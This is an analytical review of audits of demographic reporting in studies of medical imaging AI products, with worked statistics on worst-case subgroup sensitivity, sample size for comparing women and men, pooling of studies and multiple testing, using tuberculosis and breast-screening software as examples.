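Shannon Walston and Hirotaka Takita worked on both this audit and the Osaka review, so the audit isn't independent confirmation of the review. The Japanese paper also lists an affiliation with Medical AI Promotion Institute, the company with which the Osaka authors declare relationships. In their discussion, Kikuchi and colleagues argue that companies with expertise in Japan's medical data laws are "uniquely positioned" to help run validation studies across hospitals. The affiliation matters much more for the paper's recommendations than for its counts, since the inserts are public and the paper sets out what each one contains.

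Package inserts and FDA summaries are short, and a manufacturer may have published more elsewhere. Chen and colleagues searched both FDA summaries and peer-reviewed articles in an audit of devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, published as a letter in the medical journal *JAMA* in July 2025. The audit covered 24 devices that the FDA authorised between January 2015 and December 2024, according to Carey's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*. Most of the devices measure the volume of brain structures on MRI scans. For 12 of the 24, the team found nothing about training or validation data in either the summaries or the articles.

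HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices* reports that only two devices had validation data in their FDA summaries. Sex was reported for one, race or ethnicity for one and age for neither. Ten devices had validation data in journal articles, where age was reported for eight, sex for seven and race or ethnicity for none. An audit of the FDA summaries alone would therefore find almost no reporting of age or sex, while an audit of the articles alone would find that most researchers report them.

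Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues found trials on the American clinical trial registry for only 34 of the 1,357 FDA-authorised devices in their census. Nine of the 34 trials included some subgroup analysis, by sex in five trials, age in four and race or ethnicity in three. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Because these companies chose to register a trial, results by group are probably scarcer for the remaining devices.

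### Missing information in datasets

Researchers sometimes leave out race because nobody recorded it. Ong and colleagues quote one eye paper's explanation that "patient ethnicity was not provided in our data set's metadata". If the people who assemble a collection of images omit ethnicity, researchers who later test a model on it cannot report results by ethnicity unless they can trace the patients. This may affect many studies of eye software. According to Moorfields Eye Hospital, most of the validations in its review used archived image sets, which had limited diversity or poor records of basic characteristics.

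D'Amiano and colleagues found that 47 of the 118 cancer papers they reviewed (40%) had at least one public training or validation set, whose contents outsiders can check. For the other 71, readers depend on what the researchers chose to report.

In the six cancer papers that gave race, 88% of patients were White, which suggests what fuller reporting might reveal. Two of the papers used only the categories White and non-White, and across all six, the researchers identified just 507 patients as Black. Six papers are too few to represent cancer research, and papers that disclose race may have more or less diverse patients than those that don't.

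Manufacturers also disclose little about training data. In the Alzheimer's audit, the FDA summaries had some information on training data for 10 of the 24 devices. They reported sex for four, age for two and race or ethnicity for none. Articles described the training data for only five devices, but reported sex for all five and age for four.

### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

The table sets out the main audits. For comparison, the Osaka group found a breakdown by sex in 81% of the studies where one was possible, by age in 14% and by race or ethnicity in 8%.

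| Audit | Unit counted | Period | What counted as reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | 268 papers on eye AI | June 2020 to June 2023 | Authors state that they collected the item | Sex 46%; race, ethnicity or ancestry 36% |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital | 131 evaluations of 36 approved eye products | Review published in 2025 | Item given for the patients | Age 52%; sex 51%; ethnicity 21% |
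| D'Amiano and colleagues | 118 papers on cancer AI | 2016 to 2021 | Item given for at least one training or validation set | Age 58%; sex 51%; race 5% |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692 FDA devices | 1995 to 2023 | Item given in the FDA summary | Age 18%; race or ethnicity 3.6% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 FDA devices | 2024 | Item given in the FDA summary | Sex 43.5%; race or ethnicity 15.5% |
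| Windecker and colleagues | 505 FDA devices with a clinical study | Up to August 2024 | Information on subgroups | Sex 29%; age 23% |
| Salih and colleagues | 519 of 1,105 FDA summaries | 2021 to 2025 | Subgroup analysis, bias reduction or comparison between populations | 25% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 20 Japanese package inserts | Approved by the end of 2024 | Performance by age, sex or ethnicity | None |
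| Chen and colleagues | 10 Alzheimer's devices with validation data in articles | 2015 to 2024 | Item given for the validation patients | Age 8 of 10; sex 7 of 10; race or ethnicity 0 of 10 |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 34 registered trials of FDA devices | Devices authorised by December 2025 | Subgroup analysis | Sex 5; age 4; race or ethnicity 3 |

The figures for age vary widely, with 14% in the Osaka review, for example, and 58% in the cancer review. The gap could be due entirely to definitions rather than to a difference between specialties, because the Osaka group required age bands, while D'Amiano and colleagues worked with average ages. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of FDA indications statements, which set out what a device is for, provide no information on patients' age. That figure concerns the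 patients a device is meant for, who may differ from the patients in its test set.

Audits also seem to differ in what they count as "demographic" data. Muralidharan and colleagues found no demographic data for 77.9% of 692 devices. Kikuchi and colleagues cite another audit, of 691 devices, that put the share at 95.5%. The two groups of devices are almost identical, so the documents can't have changed much between the counts. The most likely explanation is that the second audit counted little besides race. It found demographic data for 4.5% of devices, which is close to the 3.6% for which the first audit found race or ethnicity and far below the 22% for which the first audit found demographic data of any kind.

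The choice of denominator can double a percentage. Windecker and colleagues divided by the 505 devices with a clinical study, which makes sense for judging the studies. A hospital choosing among all 903 devices would find information on sex subgroups for 16% of them and on age subgroups for 13%. These figures and the corrected 12% from Salih and colleagues are close to the Osaka group's 15%, but this is partly luck because each team counted something different.

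The ten audits are not fully independent of one another. The FDA audits overlap heavily, and a device from early 2024 could appear in four of them. The two eye audits may share some papers too. Most of these auditors began with a concern about bias, which could affect what they chose to emphasise.

### The pattern across the audits

Comparisons within a single audit are safer, because the same people applied the same kind of rule to the same documents. Almost every audit that counted both found that race or ethnicity was reported less often than sex, whether in eye papers, cancer papers, FDA summaries or registered trials. Among the eye and cancer audits, the gap ranged from 10 percentage points in the first eye audit to 46 in the cancer review. The exceptions are the Alzheimer's validation data in FDA summaries, where each was reported once, and the doubtful 2021 figures for NIH-funded eye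 papers.

Results by group are scarce in all of these audits. The highest share is the 33.5% that Salih and colleagues found for 2025, using a broad definition and a denominator that raises it. Windecker and colleagues found 29% for sex, Abulibdeh and colleagues found 26% for any subgroup, and the Japanese figure is zero. The Osaka group's 15% is well within this range. These figures make it hard to argue that radiology is unusually bad, or that the one person who did the counting missed most of the results by group.

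The high Osaka figure looks unusual. Four in five of the radiology studies gave the number of women and men, compared with about half of the eye and cancer papers. Counting sex and gender separately explains part of the gap with the first eye audit, but not the gap with Moorfields or the cancer review. Researchers who test radiology products may describe their patients better than most. If so, studies in other fields more often lack even the patient numbers needed to compare women and men.

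## What an overall accuracy figure can hide

A product can do well overall but badly for one group of patients, especially a small one. To show how badly, Walston and colleagues calculated the lowest sensitivity a group could have, given the product's overall sensitivity and the group's share of the test set.

Suppose 100 patients in a test set have the disease, 47 women and 53 men. The software finds 84 of them and misses 16, so its overall sensitivity is 84%. If all 16 missed patients are women, the software found only 31 of the 47 women (66%) but all the men. If all 16 are men, it found 37 of the 53 men (70%) and all the women. If a paper gives only the 84%, readers can't tell whether either of these happened or the missed patients included both women and men.

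### The formula

Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivity in the group of interest (G) and the sensitivity among everyone else (E). If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients with the disease, then:

S = x × G + (1 − x) × E

With S and x fixed, a lower G requires a higher E, and E can't exceed 100%. Setting E to 1 and solving for G therefore gives the group's lowest possible sensitivity:

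minimum G = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Here 1 − S is the share of diseased patients whom the software missed, and dividing it by x gives the share missed within the one group if all the missed patients belonged to it. With the numbers above, 1 − 0.16 / 0.47 is 0.66, or 31 out of 47.

If a group makes up 14 of the 100 diseased patients, the software could have missed all 14 of them, because it missed 16 patients in total. It would still have found 84 of the other 86. The formula gives a minimum of −14%, which in practice means zero. The minimum is zero whenever the group's share of the diseased patients is no larger than the share the software missed.

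The 84% in this example is the average of 64 sensitivity values that Walston and colleagues collected from 27 studies of Lunit INSIGHT CXR. The 47% is women's average share of the test sets, and the 14% is a typical share for Asian patients. No single study had all these numbers, so the 66% is an illustration and is not evidence of how Lunit's product performs for women. Lunit's product is also an odd choice for this example, since nearly half of the studies of it did give results by group.

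In their supplement, Walston and colleagues repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups. Each group's share of patients is its median across the datasets, apparently rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. The table gives each group's lowest possible sensitivity at four levels of overall sensitivity, with the group's share in brackets.

| Overall sensitivity | White (64.8%) | Asian (14.0%) | Black or African American (9.8%) | Hispanic (6.8%) | Other (4.5%) |
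|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 85% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 92% | 64% | 49% | 26% | 0% |

In such a dataset, an overall figure mostly reflects performance on White patients. The product would need an overall sensitivity of 87% to guarantee at least 80% for White patients. Guaranteeing the same for Black patients would take 98% overall, which few products reach.

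The zeros in a row can't all be true at once, because each missed patient counts only once. At 90% overall, the software misses 10 patients in every 100. If those 10 include all the Black patients, almost none of them can be Asian or Hispanic.

### Which share to use

Sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the disease, so x has to be the group's share of those patients. Walston and colleagues instead used the group's share of the whole test set, which is the same only if the disease is as common in the group as in the test set overall. The correct x is the group's share of the test set multiplied by the disease's prevalence in the group and divided by its prevalence in the whole test set.

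The difference can be large. Suppose women are still 47% of everyone tested but only 30 of the 100 patients with the disease. If all 16 missed patients are women, the software found 14 of the 30, and the minimum detection rate for women falls from 66% to 47%.

Tuberculosis, the disease the review uses for its other calculation, is often more common in men. In the Ugandan screening study by Sung and colleagues, women were 55% of the people screened but 93 of the 382 (24%) with a positive sputum test. A product with an overall sensitivity of 84% could have a sensitivity as low as 71% for women if they made up 55% of the people with tuberculosis, and as low as 34% if they made up 24%.

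One of the review's tuberculosis datasets has the same problem. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021) tested the products on X-rays from 1,032 people in Vietnam. Women made up 31% of the group but only 26 of the 133 people (20%) with tuberculosis. The researchers set each product's threshold first to match the sensitivity of an expert human reader, then to match that of a less experienced one. One of the products, qXR, missed six people with tuberculosis at the first threshold and 24 at the second.

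| Threshold matched to | Overall sensitivity | Minimum for women, using their share of everyone tested | Minimum for women, using their share of people with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reader | 95.5% | 85% | 77% |
| Less experienced reader | 82.0% | 42% | 8% |

The error goes the other way for men, who were 69% of the people tested but 80% of those with tuberculosis. At the second threshold, the review's method gives a minimum of 74%, but the true minimum is 78%.

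A group's share of the test set isn't enough to work out the lowest possible sensitivity for that group. Suppose a paper reports 470 women among 1,000 patients, and the software missed 16 of the 100 people with tuberculosis. Those 16 could be the only women who had the disease, which would make sensitivity for women 0%. The review therefore understates its own point when it says that sensitivity for women "can be as low as 66%". Readers can't correct the calculation from the review's table of tuberculosis datasets, because it lists how many men and women were tested but not how many of each had the disease.

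The same formula works for other measures, provided x is the group's share of the patients on whom the measure is based. For specificity, these are the patients without the disease. In the Vietnamese dataset, women were 294 of the 899 people without the disease, or 33%, close to their 31% share of everyone tested. When a disease is uncommon, most people in the test set don't have it, so the review's shortcut causes little error for specificity. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the software classifies correctly, so for accuracy x is exactly the group's share of the whole test set.

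The lowest specificity that an overall figure allows for a group can easily be zero, because screening software often produces many false positives. In the Zambian tuberculosis study, the software produced 973 false positives, which was more than the number of men without the disease (972) or the number of women without it (629). The overall specificity therefore could not rule out a specificity of zero for either men or women, though the published figures for both were well above zero.

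The formula doesn't work for AUC, because the overall AUC isn't a weighted average of the AUCs within the groups. AUC compares pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without, and in many pairs the two patients come from different groups.

### How likely the worst case is

A product would perform at the minimum only if all its mistakes fell in one group, which would be very strange. If sex had nothing to do with which of the 100 patients the software missed, the chance that all 16 would be women is about one in 900,000. Bias could make this result more likely, but it would still be surprising if the software found every man with the disease.

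Where researchers have published results by sex, those results are far above the possible minimum. In the Zambian study, the software missed 28 people with tuberculosis, 11 of them women, and its sensitivity for women was 85%. If all 28 had been women, it would have been 63%. Women still accounted for 39% of the misses, though they were only 26% of the people with tuberculosis.

In the Vietnamese dataset, the minimum of 8% for women looks even less realistic. Codlin and colleagues give the AUC by sex for the seven best products. It was higher for women in all seven, although none of the differences was statistically significant. For qXR, it was 0.85 for women and 0.80 for men. An AUC doesn't give the sensitivity at a particular threshold, but these figures would be very hard to reconcile with software that misses 24 of 26 women.

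Assuming a plausible maximum sensitivity, c, for everyone else instead of 100% gives a more realistic minimum. The formula becomes c − (c − S) / x. The table applies it to an overall sensitivity of 84%.

| Highest plausible sensitivity for everyone else | Minimum for women (47 of 100 diseased patients) | Minimum for a group of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 0% |
| 95% | 72% | 16% |
| 90% | 77% | 47% |

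People will disagree about where to set the ceiling, but the table suggests that the review's argument is much stronger for small groups than for women. Even if the software finds no more than 90% of other diseased patients, it could still miss more than half of the diseased patients in a group of 14.

### What the overall figure can and cannot show

Social scientists have used this kind of calculation for decades. They often know totals for each district, such as turnout and racial make-up, but not how each group voted. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) gives the example of Black voters' support for Donald Trump. Precinct totals can set upper and lower limits on that support but can't give the exact figure. The standard bounds date from a 1953 paper by Duncan and Davis. They need no assumptions about how people behave, but they are usually wide.

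The standard bounds can be too wide to establish even a difference most people would consider obvious. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) used American county data to test whether Democrats were vaccinated against COVID-19 at a higher rate than Republicans. The bounds could not rule out equal rates. The team then assumed that any difference between the parties within a county runs in the same direction as the effect of living among more members of one's own party. This assumption narrowed the range for the gap by about 67% and put the vaccination rate at 61–81% for Democrats and 33–56% for Republicans.

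Elzayn and colleagues also show that nobody can tighten the standard bounds without further information, because every value inside them is compatible with the data. This applies to the review's formula too, once x is the right share. If a paper gives only the overall sensitivity and the number of diseased patients in each group, no statistical method can determine the sensitivity for women.

A little more detail can help, however, even if it isn't about sex. Suppose the 100 diseased patients came from two hospitals:

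| Hospital | Women with the disease | Men with the disease | Missed by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 40 | 14 |
| Second | 37 | 13 | 2 |
| Both | 47 | 53 | 16 |

The software can have missed at most 10 women at the first hospital, because only 10 women there had the disease. It can therefore have missed at most 12 women in total, which raises the minimum for women from 66% to 74%. Publishing results by hospital, with the number of women and men who had the disease at each, thus narrows the range without any analysis by sex. Averaging results across studies, as the review does for Lunit's product, loses this information.

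Researchers with access to individual patients' results can do much better. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate a model's average error in the group where it performs worst, among all groups that make up at least a chosen share of the dataset, say 5% of the patients. The user decides which characteristics may define the group, such as age and race, so the method can include combinations that a separate table for each characteristic would miss. In their example of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, errors varied considerably more between groups when they considered age and race together.

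If the user allows every feature of the input and the correct answer to define the group, the method can pick out exactly the patients whom the model gets wrong. Li and colleagues describe this as the most conservative version, and for a measure like sensitivity it reduces to the review's formula. Actual demographic groups rarely do this badly, because groups such as women or Asian patients don't consist almost entirely of people whom the software misreads.

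Walston and colleagues mostly treat the calculation as an illustration, which it is, but their formula does prove that a good overall figure can't by itself rule out a large gap between groups. A hospital that sees "84% sensitivity" shouldn't assume 84% for its female patients, and certainly not for a group that made up a small part of the test set.

But they also use these estimates to caution readers that a product may work less well for underrepresented groups than its overall figure suggests. The arithmetic gives no more reason to expect lower performance than higher. An overall sensitivity of 84% is consistent with a sensitivity of either 0% or 100% in a group of 14. The formula also doesn't account for how well the training data represented the group, although poor representation is the usual reason for worrying about small groups.

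Any reason to expect worse performance for a particular group has to come from something other than the overall accuracy figure, mainly from studies that measured performance in that group. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites a study in which CAD4TB's sensitivity was 88% in women and 98% in men.

The formula also doesn't depend on the number of patients. It gives the same 66% for 100 diseased patients as for 100,000, so a larger study with the same proportions doesn't raise the minimum unless its researchers publish the results by group. Once they do, the worst-case calculation becomes unnecessary, and the main uncertainty is how much of any difference between groups is due to chance.

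## How many patients a comparison between groups needs

If software finds 90% of the men with a disease and 80% of the women with it, the gap may reflect a weakness in the software or luck. With 20 ill patients of each sex, the gap amounts to two more missed women, which could be luck, but with 2,000 of each it amounts to 200, and luck is not a plausible explanation.

Walston and colleagues estimated how many patients a tuberculosis study needs to compare women and men, then checked 21 datasets from 16 papers against that number. They chose tuberculosis for convenience, because WHO sets a standard target for sensitivity and papers often give the prevalence. By their estimate, 14 of the 21 datasets were too small.

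### The calculation

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A study with less power is underpowered, and its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

In their supplement, Walston and colleagues give a formula for n, the number of patients with the disease needed in each of two equal groups:

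n = [zα × √(2p(1 − p)) + zβ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Symbol | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.90 | Target sensitivity |
| p₁ | 0.95 | Sensitivity in one group, five points above the target |
| p₂ | 0.85 | Sensitivity in the other group, five points below it |
| zα | 1.96 | Keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the groups don't differ |
| zβ | 0.84 | Sets the power at 80% |

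The two square roots measure how much chance affects the comparison, the first if the groups have the same sensitivity and the second if they have different sensitivities. With these values, the first term is 1.96 × √0.18, or 0.832, and the second is 0.84 × √0.175, or 0.351. Their sum is 1.183, and its square is 1.399. Dividing by 0.10², or 0.01, gives 139.9, so the study needs about 140 women and 140 men with tuberculosis.

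Most people in a test set don't have the disease, so the last step is to divide by the prevalence. At a prevalence of 10%, the study needs 1,399 people of each sex, or 2,798 altogether.

The group's example of a study too small for this comparison is *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays* (Bosman, Ayakaka and colleagues, 2024), which tested CAD4TB on adults with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa. Its main analysis covered 1,232 people, fewer than the formula requires for one sex alone and less than half the number needed to compare the sexes. The study was about the right size for its own purpose, because the researchers had planned for 1,383 participants, enough to estimate sensitivity for everyone together to within five points.

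### The 21 datasets

The table shows five of the datasets. The last column is a recalculation for a smaller gap, explained below.

| Patients | Prevalence | Men | Women | Needed per sex, ten-point gap | Needed per sex, five-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,954 | 15.3% | 16,078 | 7,876 | 915 | about 3,700 |
| 12,890 | 19.0% | 8,765 | 4,125 | 737 | about 3,000 |
| 5,565 | 15.3% | 2,756 | 2,809 | 915 | about 3,700 |
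| 1,232 | 10.0% | 553 | 679 | 1,399 | about 5,600 |
| 3,047 | 0.2% | 2,162 | 885 | 85,278 | about 343,000 |

The largest dataset comes from *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, in which Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) tested five products on 23,954 people attending three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Of these people, 3,675 had tuberculosis. The dataset has more than eight times as many women as the formula requires.

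The dataset of 3,047 people is much larger than the southern African one but far less useful for comparing sensitivity. The calculated requirement of 85,278 people per sex implies that only five people in the dataset had tuberculosis. Walston and colleagues list a sensitivity of 65% for it, which can't simply be the share of those five people whom the software detected.

Like the group's worst-case calculation, this one assumes that tuberculosis is equally common in both sexes, which it often isn't. The assumption is harmless for the Bangladeshi dataset, because even if tuberculosis were only a third as common among the women as in the dataset overall, about 400 of them would have it.

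### Not a Wilson interval

The formula that Walston and colleagues call the Wilson confidence interval equation is actually the textbook formula for the number of patients needed to compare two proportions. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) give the same expression for that purpose in *Statistical primer*, with p as the average of p₁ and p₂.

Wilson's method does a different job. It gives a confidence interval for a single proportion, as in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If software finds a share p of n patients, and z is 1.96, the 95% interval runs between these two limits:

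[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose the software detects tuberculosis in 126 of 140 women who have it, or 90%. The interval runs from 83.9% to 93.9%, about five points either side of its midpoint. It describes how precisely the study has measured sensitivity in women. Calculating it doesn't involve a comparison with men or the study's statistical power. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998), one of the papers the Osaka group cite for their equation, also presents it as an interval for one proportion.

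Measuring one group's sensitivity to within five points takes about 140 patients, and detecting a ten-point gap between two groups with 80% power happens to take about 140 per group. At 90% power, the comparison needs 187 per group, but the number needed for the Wilson interval stays the same because its formula has no term for power. The coincidence at 80% power may be why nobody noticed the wrong name.

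The formula gives 140 patients per sex for finding a ten-point difference, between 95% and 85%. The group describe their assumptions as "a precision of 5%" and "a half-width of 5%". These terms don't affect the arithmetic, but they make it sound as if 140 patients per sex were enough to find a five-point difference.

For a five-point gap, between 92.5% and 87.5%, the same formula gives about 563 patients with tuberculosis per sex. At 10% prevalence, that means about 5,600 people of each sex. As Hickey and colleagues note, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. The number of datasets that are too small rises from 14 to 19 of the 21, and only the two largest have enough patients. A study with 140 patients per sex would detect a five-point gap only about 29% of the time.

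How small a gap a study should be able to detect is a medical judgement. Among 5,000 women with tuberculosis, a sensitivity five percentage points lower means 250 more missed cases, which most programmes would presumably want to know about. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) describes assuming too large a difference as the most common error in planning a comparison of two groups. Walston and colleagues rightly call their own threshold "generous".

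### Specificity and unequal groups

The group suggest using the same formula for specificity, but as printed it would give the wrong number of patients. Specificity is measured in people without the disease, so the last step should divide by 1 minus the prevalence, as *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* does.

With the correction, only 10 of the 21 datasets are too small. This assumes the aim is to detect a gap between 75% specificity in one sex and 65% in the other, on either side of WHO's 70% minimum for this kind of test. Detecting that gap takes about 328 people without tuberculosis per sex, or 365 per sex including those with it, at 10% prevalence. The southern African study is easily large enough, and so is the dataset with five cases of tuberculosis.

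The supplement also has a version of the formula for groups of unequal size, which the authors recommend for race and ethnicity. This version contains a more serious mistake. It defines k as the size of the second group divided by the size of the first, and it presents the result as the number needed in the second group. The *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, an Indian veterinary research institute, gives the textbook version, in which the result is the number needed in the first group and is multiplied by k to get the number for the second. The textbook version also weights the average sensitivity by group size, while the supplement uses the midpoint.

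Suppose the second group is half the size of the first and has the lower sensitivity. The textbook formula gives 197 patients with the disease for the larger group and 99 for the smaller. The supplement's version gives about 220 for the smaller group, and therefore about 440 for the larger. Those numbers can't be right, because 140 in each group would be enough.

The error grows as the second group gets smaller. In the review's typical dataset, Black patients are 9.8% of the total. Comparing them with everyone else, at 10% prevalence, requires about 6,500 patients by the textbook formula and about 80,000 by the supplement's version. The review's main result isn't affected, since it uses the version for equal groups. But Walston and colleagues also advise researchers to use their formula to choose the size of benchmark datasets, and anyone who did so for a small minority group could wrongly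 conclude that the comparison was not feasible.

### Combining small studies

Walston and colleagues conclude that 14 of the datasets "are likely underpowered for sex subgroup meta-analysis". This doesn't follow from their calculation, which applies to a single study. Researchers usually do a meta-analysis because the individual studies are too small. Hickey and colleagues argue for publishing underpowered trials for this reason, provided the researchers are fully open about them and work hard to limit other sources of bias.

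Suppose a study has 28 women and 28 men with tuberculosis, a fifth of what the formula requires. If sensitivity is about 90%, the study's estimate of the difference in sensitivity between women and men has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless. Five such studies combined have a margin of about seven points, the same as one study with 140 of each sex, and twenty have a margin of 3.5 points. The studies can be combined this way only if each one publishes the number of women and men with the disease and how many of each the software found.

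For example, six of the 21 datasets in the review's table come from a single paper, and each falls short of the review's threshold on its own. Five have fewer than 200 patients. Together, the six contain about 700 people with tuberculosis. If the disease was equally common in both sexes, roughly 290 of them were women, which is twice the threshold.

The group also found ten studies of CAD4TB, six of which had enough patients of both sexes. They say these are too few for an adequately powered meta-analysis. But if each of the six has at least 140 women and 140 men with tuberculosis, together they have at least 840 of each, which is more than enough to detect a five-point gap.

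A better argument against pooling is that the studies may have measured different things. For example, they tested different versions of the CAD4TB software. Qin and colleagues and Bosman and colleagues used version 7, while a study of 2,370 adults in Karachi, described in *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* (2025), used version 6.

Sensitivity at the same threshold also differs between products. Qin and colleagues found that at a threshold of 0.8, JF CXR-1 had a sensitivity of 93.0% and InferReadDR had 35.4%. Most of the five products in that study also did better among people who walked in than among those whom doctors had referred, and all five did worse in people who had previously had tuberculosis.

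Comparing women with men within each study, then averaging the gaps, removes only part of this problem. Both sexes in a study had the same software and threshold, but the gap can still vary between studies. The counts below for Bosman and colleagues are calculated from their published percentages.

| Study | Software | Women with tuberculosis found | Men with tuberculosis found |
|---|---|---|---|
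| Bosman and colleagues | CAD4TB | 88 of 93 (94.6%) | 35 of 44 (79.5%) |
| Somwe and colleagues | InferRead DR Chest | 64 of 75 (85.3%) | 197 of 214 (92.1%) |
| Both | | 152 of 168 (90.5%) | 232 of 258 (89.9%) |

The gaps between the sexes in the two studies point in opposite directions and differ by more than chance would easily explain (p ≈ 0.006). Adding the studies together hides this and makes the sexes look equal, and averaging the two gaps with the usual statistical weights also gives a figure close to zero. Nobody should pool two different products, but the same thing could happen with two versions of one product. A careful meta-analyst therefore checks whether the studies agree before reporting an average.

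Results from small studies are still worth reporting. If the southern African team had left out their figures by sex because the study was underpowered, nobody could have noticed the disagreement. An underpowered study can also still detect differences. In this one, an exact test on the counts in the table gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the gap in sensitivity. Specificity was 57.7% for women and 80.4% for men, a gap far too large to be chance.

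The size of the gap in sensitivity is much less certain and could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Small studies also tend to overestimate the gaps they detect. With 93 women and 44 men, only a gap of about 11 points or more would be statistically significant, so if the true gap is five points, any significant result would overstate it.

### False alarms from testing many groups

The more groups researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference that isn't there. Suppose a product works equally well for everyone, and a study compares its sensitivity across two sexes, three age bands and five racial groups. That is one comparison for sex, three for age and ten for race, or 14 in all. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference and they are independent, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Testing specificity as well raises that chance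 to 76%.

The same problem affects the whole literature. If all 453 studies in the review to which sex applies had tested for a sex difference, and none existed, about 23 would have found one by chance. If researchers published only the striking results, readers would read about 23 products that seemed biased and never learn of the other 430 tests.

Qin and colleagues compared the AUC for women and men for each of the five products they studied. Two did significantly better in men, JF CXR-1 with a p-value of 0.0045 and Lunit INSIGHT CXR with 0.020. The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With five tests the limit is 0.01, so only the result for JF CXR-1 remains significant.

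But the team also compared three age groups and people with and without earlier tuberculosis, which brings the total to 25 tests even without the comparisons by source of referral. Bonferroni's correction then lowers the limit for p-values to 0.002, and neither sex difference meets it. The poorer performance in people over 60 does, with p-values below one in a million for all five products. The correction is strict, especially when every product reads the same X-rays, so the sex differences could still be real. They need confirming in other patients, and the AUCs in the Vietnamese study by Codlin and colleagues differed in the opposite direction.

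Statisticians largely agree on how to make such analyses credible. Researchers should choose a small number of comparisons before seeing the data, give a reason for each, and label any later ones as exploratory. They should report every comparison they made and account for the number when judging significance. They should also test the difference between the groups directly. A product can meet a target in men and miss it in women simply because the study included fewer women. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap can also mislead. In the southern African study, the intervals for women (87.9–98.2%) and men (64.7–90.2%) overlap slightly, but a direct test finds a significant difference.

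Bosman and colleagues followed several of these rules. They specified eight sets of subgroups in advance, including gender and age, and said that one further analysis was unplanned. Before correction for multiple comparisons, CAD4TB's AUC differed significantly by history of tuberculosis (p = 0.02) and by country (p = 0.04). Neither difference is significant at the corrected threshold for eight comparisons, which is about 0.006. At that threshold, the difference between women and men is significant for specificity but not for sensitivity.

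Researchers can follow these rules and still take the advice of Walston and colleagues to report demographic data even where nobody expects a difference, as long as they separate publishing results from testing them. A paper can give the counts for every group, with a confidence interval for each, and reserve significance tests for the few comparisons the researchers planned. Wilson's interval is well suited to this. In calculations by Agresti and Coull for samples of 15 people, the usual textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 82% of the time on average, while Wilson's did so 95.3% of the time.

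## Evidence that medical AI works less well for some groups

Researchers have compared many medical imaging models across patient groups, and the performance gaps by age are the largest and most consistent. Several studies found lower sensitivity for Black patients than White patients, usually by a few percentage points, while others found no clear difference or a gap in the opposite direction. Many of these results come from models that researchers built for a study, and only some from products that hospitals can buy.

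### How a gap can arise

The best-known cause is a shortage of training examples. A network is trained to make fewer errors on its training images, and each image usually counts the same. If only 4% of the patients are Black, errors on their images hardly affect the total. Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) report in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* that 4% of the patients in the training data for Lunit INSIGHT DBT, a product that reads three-dimensional mammograms, were Black and 85% were White.

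A network can still perform well for a group that makes up a small share of its training data. If tumours look the same in Black and White women, the network can learn to recognise them from images of either group.

Poor labels are another cause. Software labelled most images in the large public collections of chest X-rays by reading radiologists' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an image that the software labelled as pneumonia even though the radiologist had written that nothing suggested it. They had two radiologists check 240 images from two of the collections. Agreement with the labels ranged from 49% to 59%, depending on the radiologist and the collection.

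Labelling errors create a gap in accuracy between groups if they are more common in one group. Suppose doctors overlook a disease more often in women. Many ill women then enter the training data labelled as healthy, and the network learns to overlook similar cases. A test that uses labels from the same source won't reveal the problem, because it counts the missed diagnoses as correct.

A product can also do worse in a group whose disease is harder to see. Lunit INSIGHT DBT detected 83% of invasive breast cancers but 55% of non-invasive ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Its sensitivity would be lower in a group with a larger share of non-invasive cancers, even if race did not affect how the software reads an image.

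A model's accuracy can also depend on how a scan is made. In *BenchX*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that look for pancreatic tumours on CT scans. In one collection of scans, the best model found 71% of the tumours on scans taken when an injected dye had reached the veins, but 14% on scans without dye. Doctors often avoid the dye in people with weak kidneys, who tend to be older, so a model like this could do badly in older people for a reason that has little to do with age itself.

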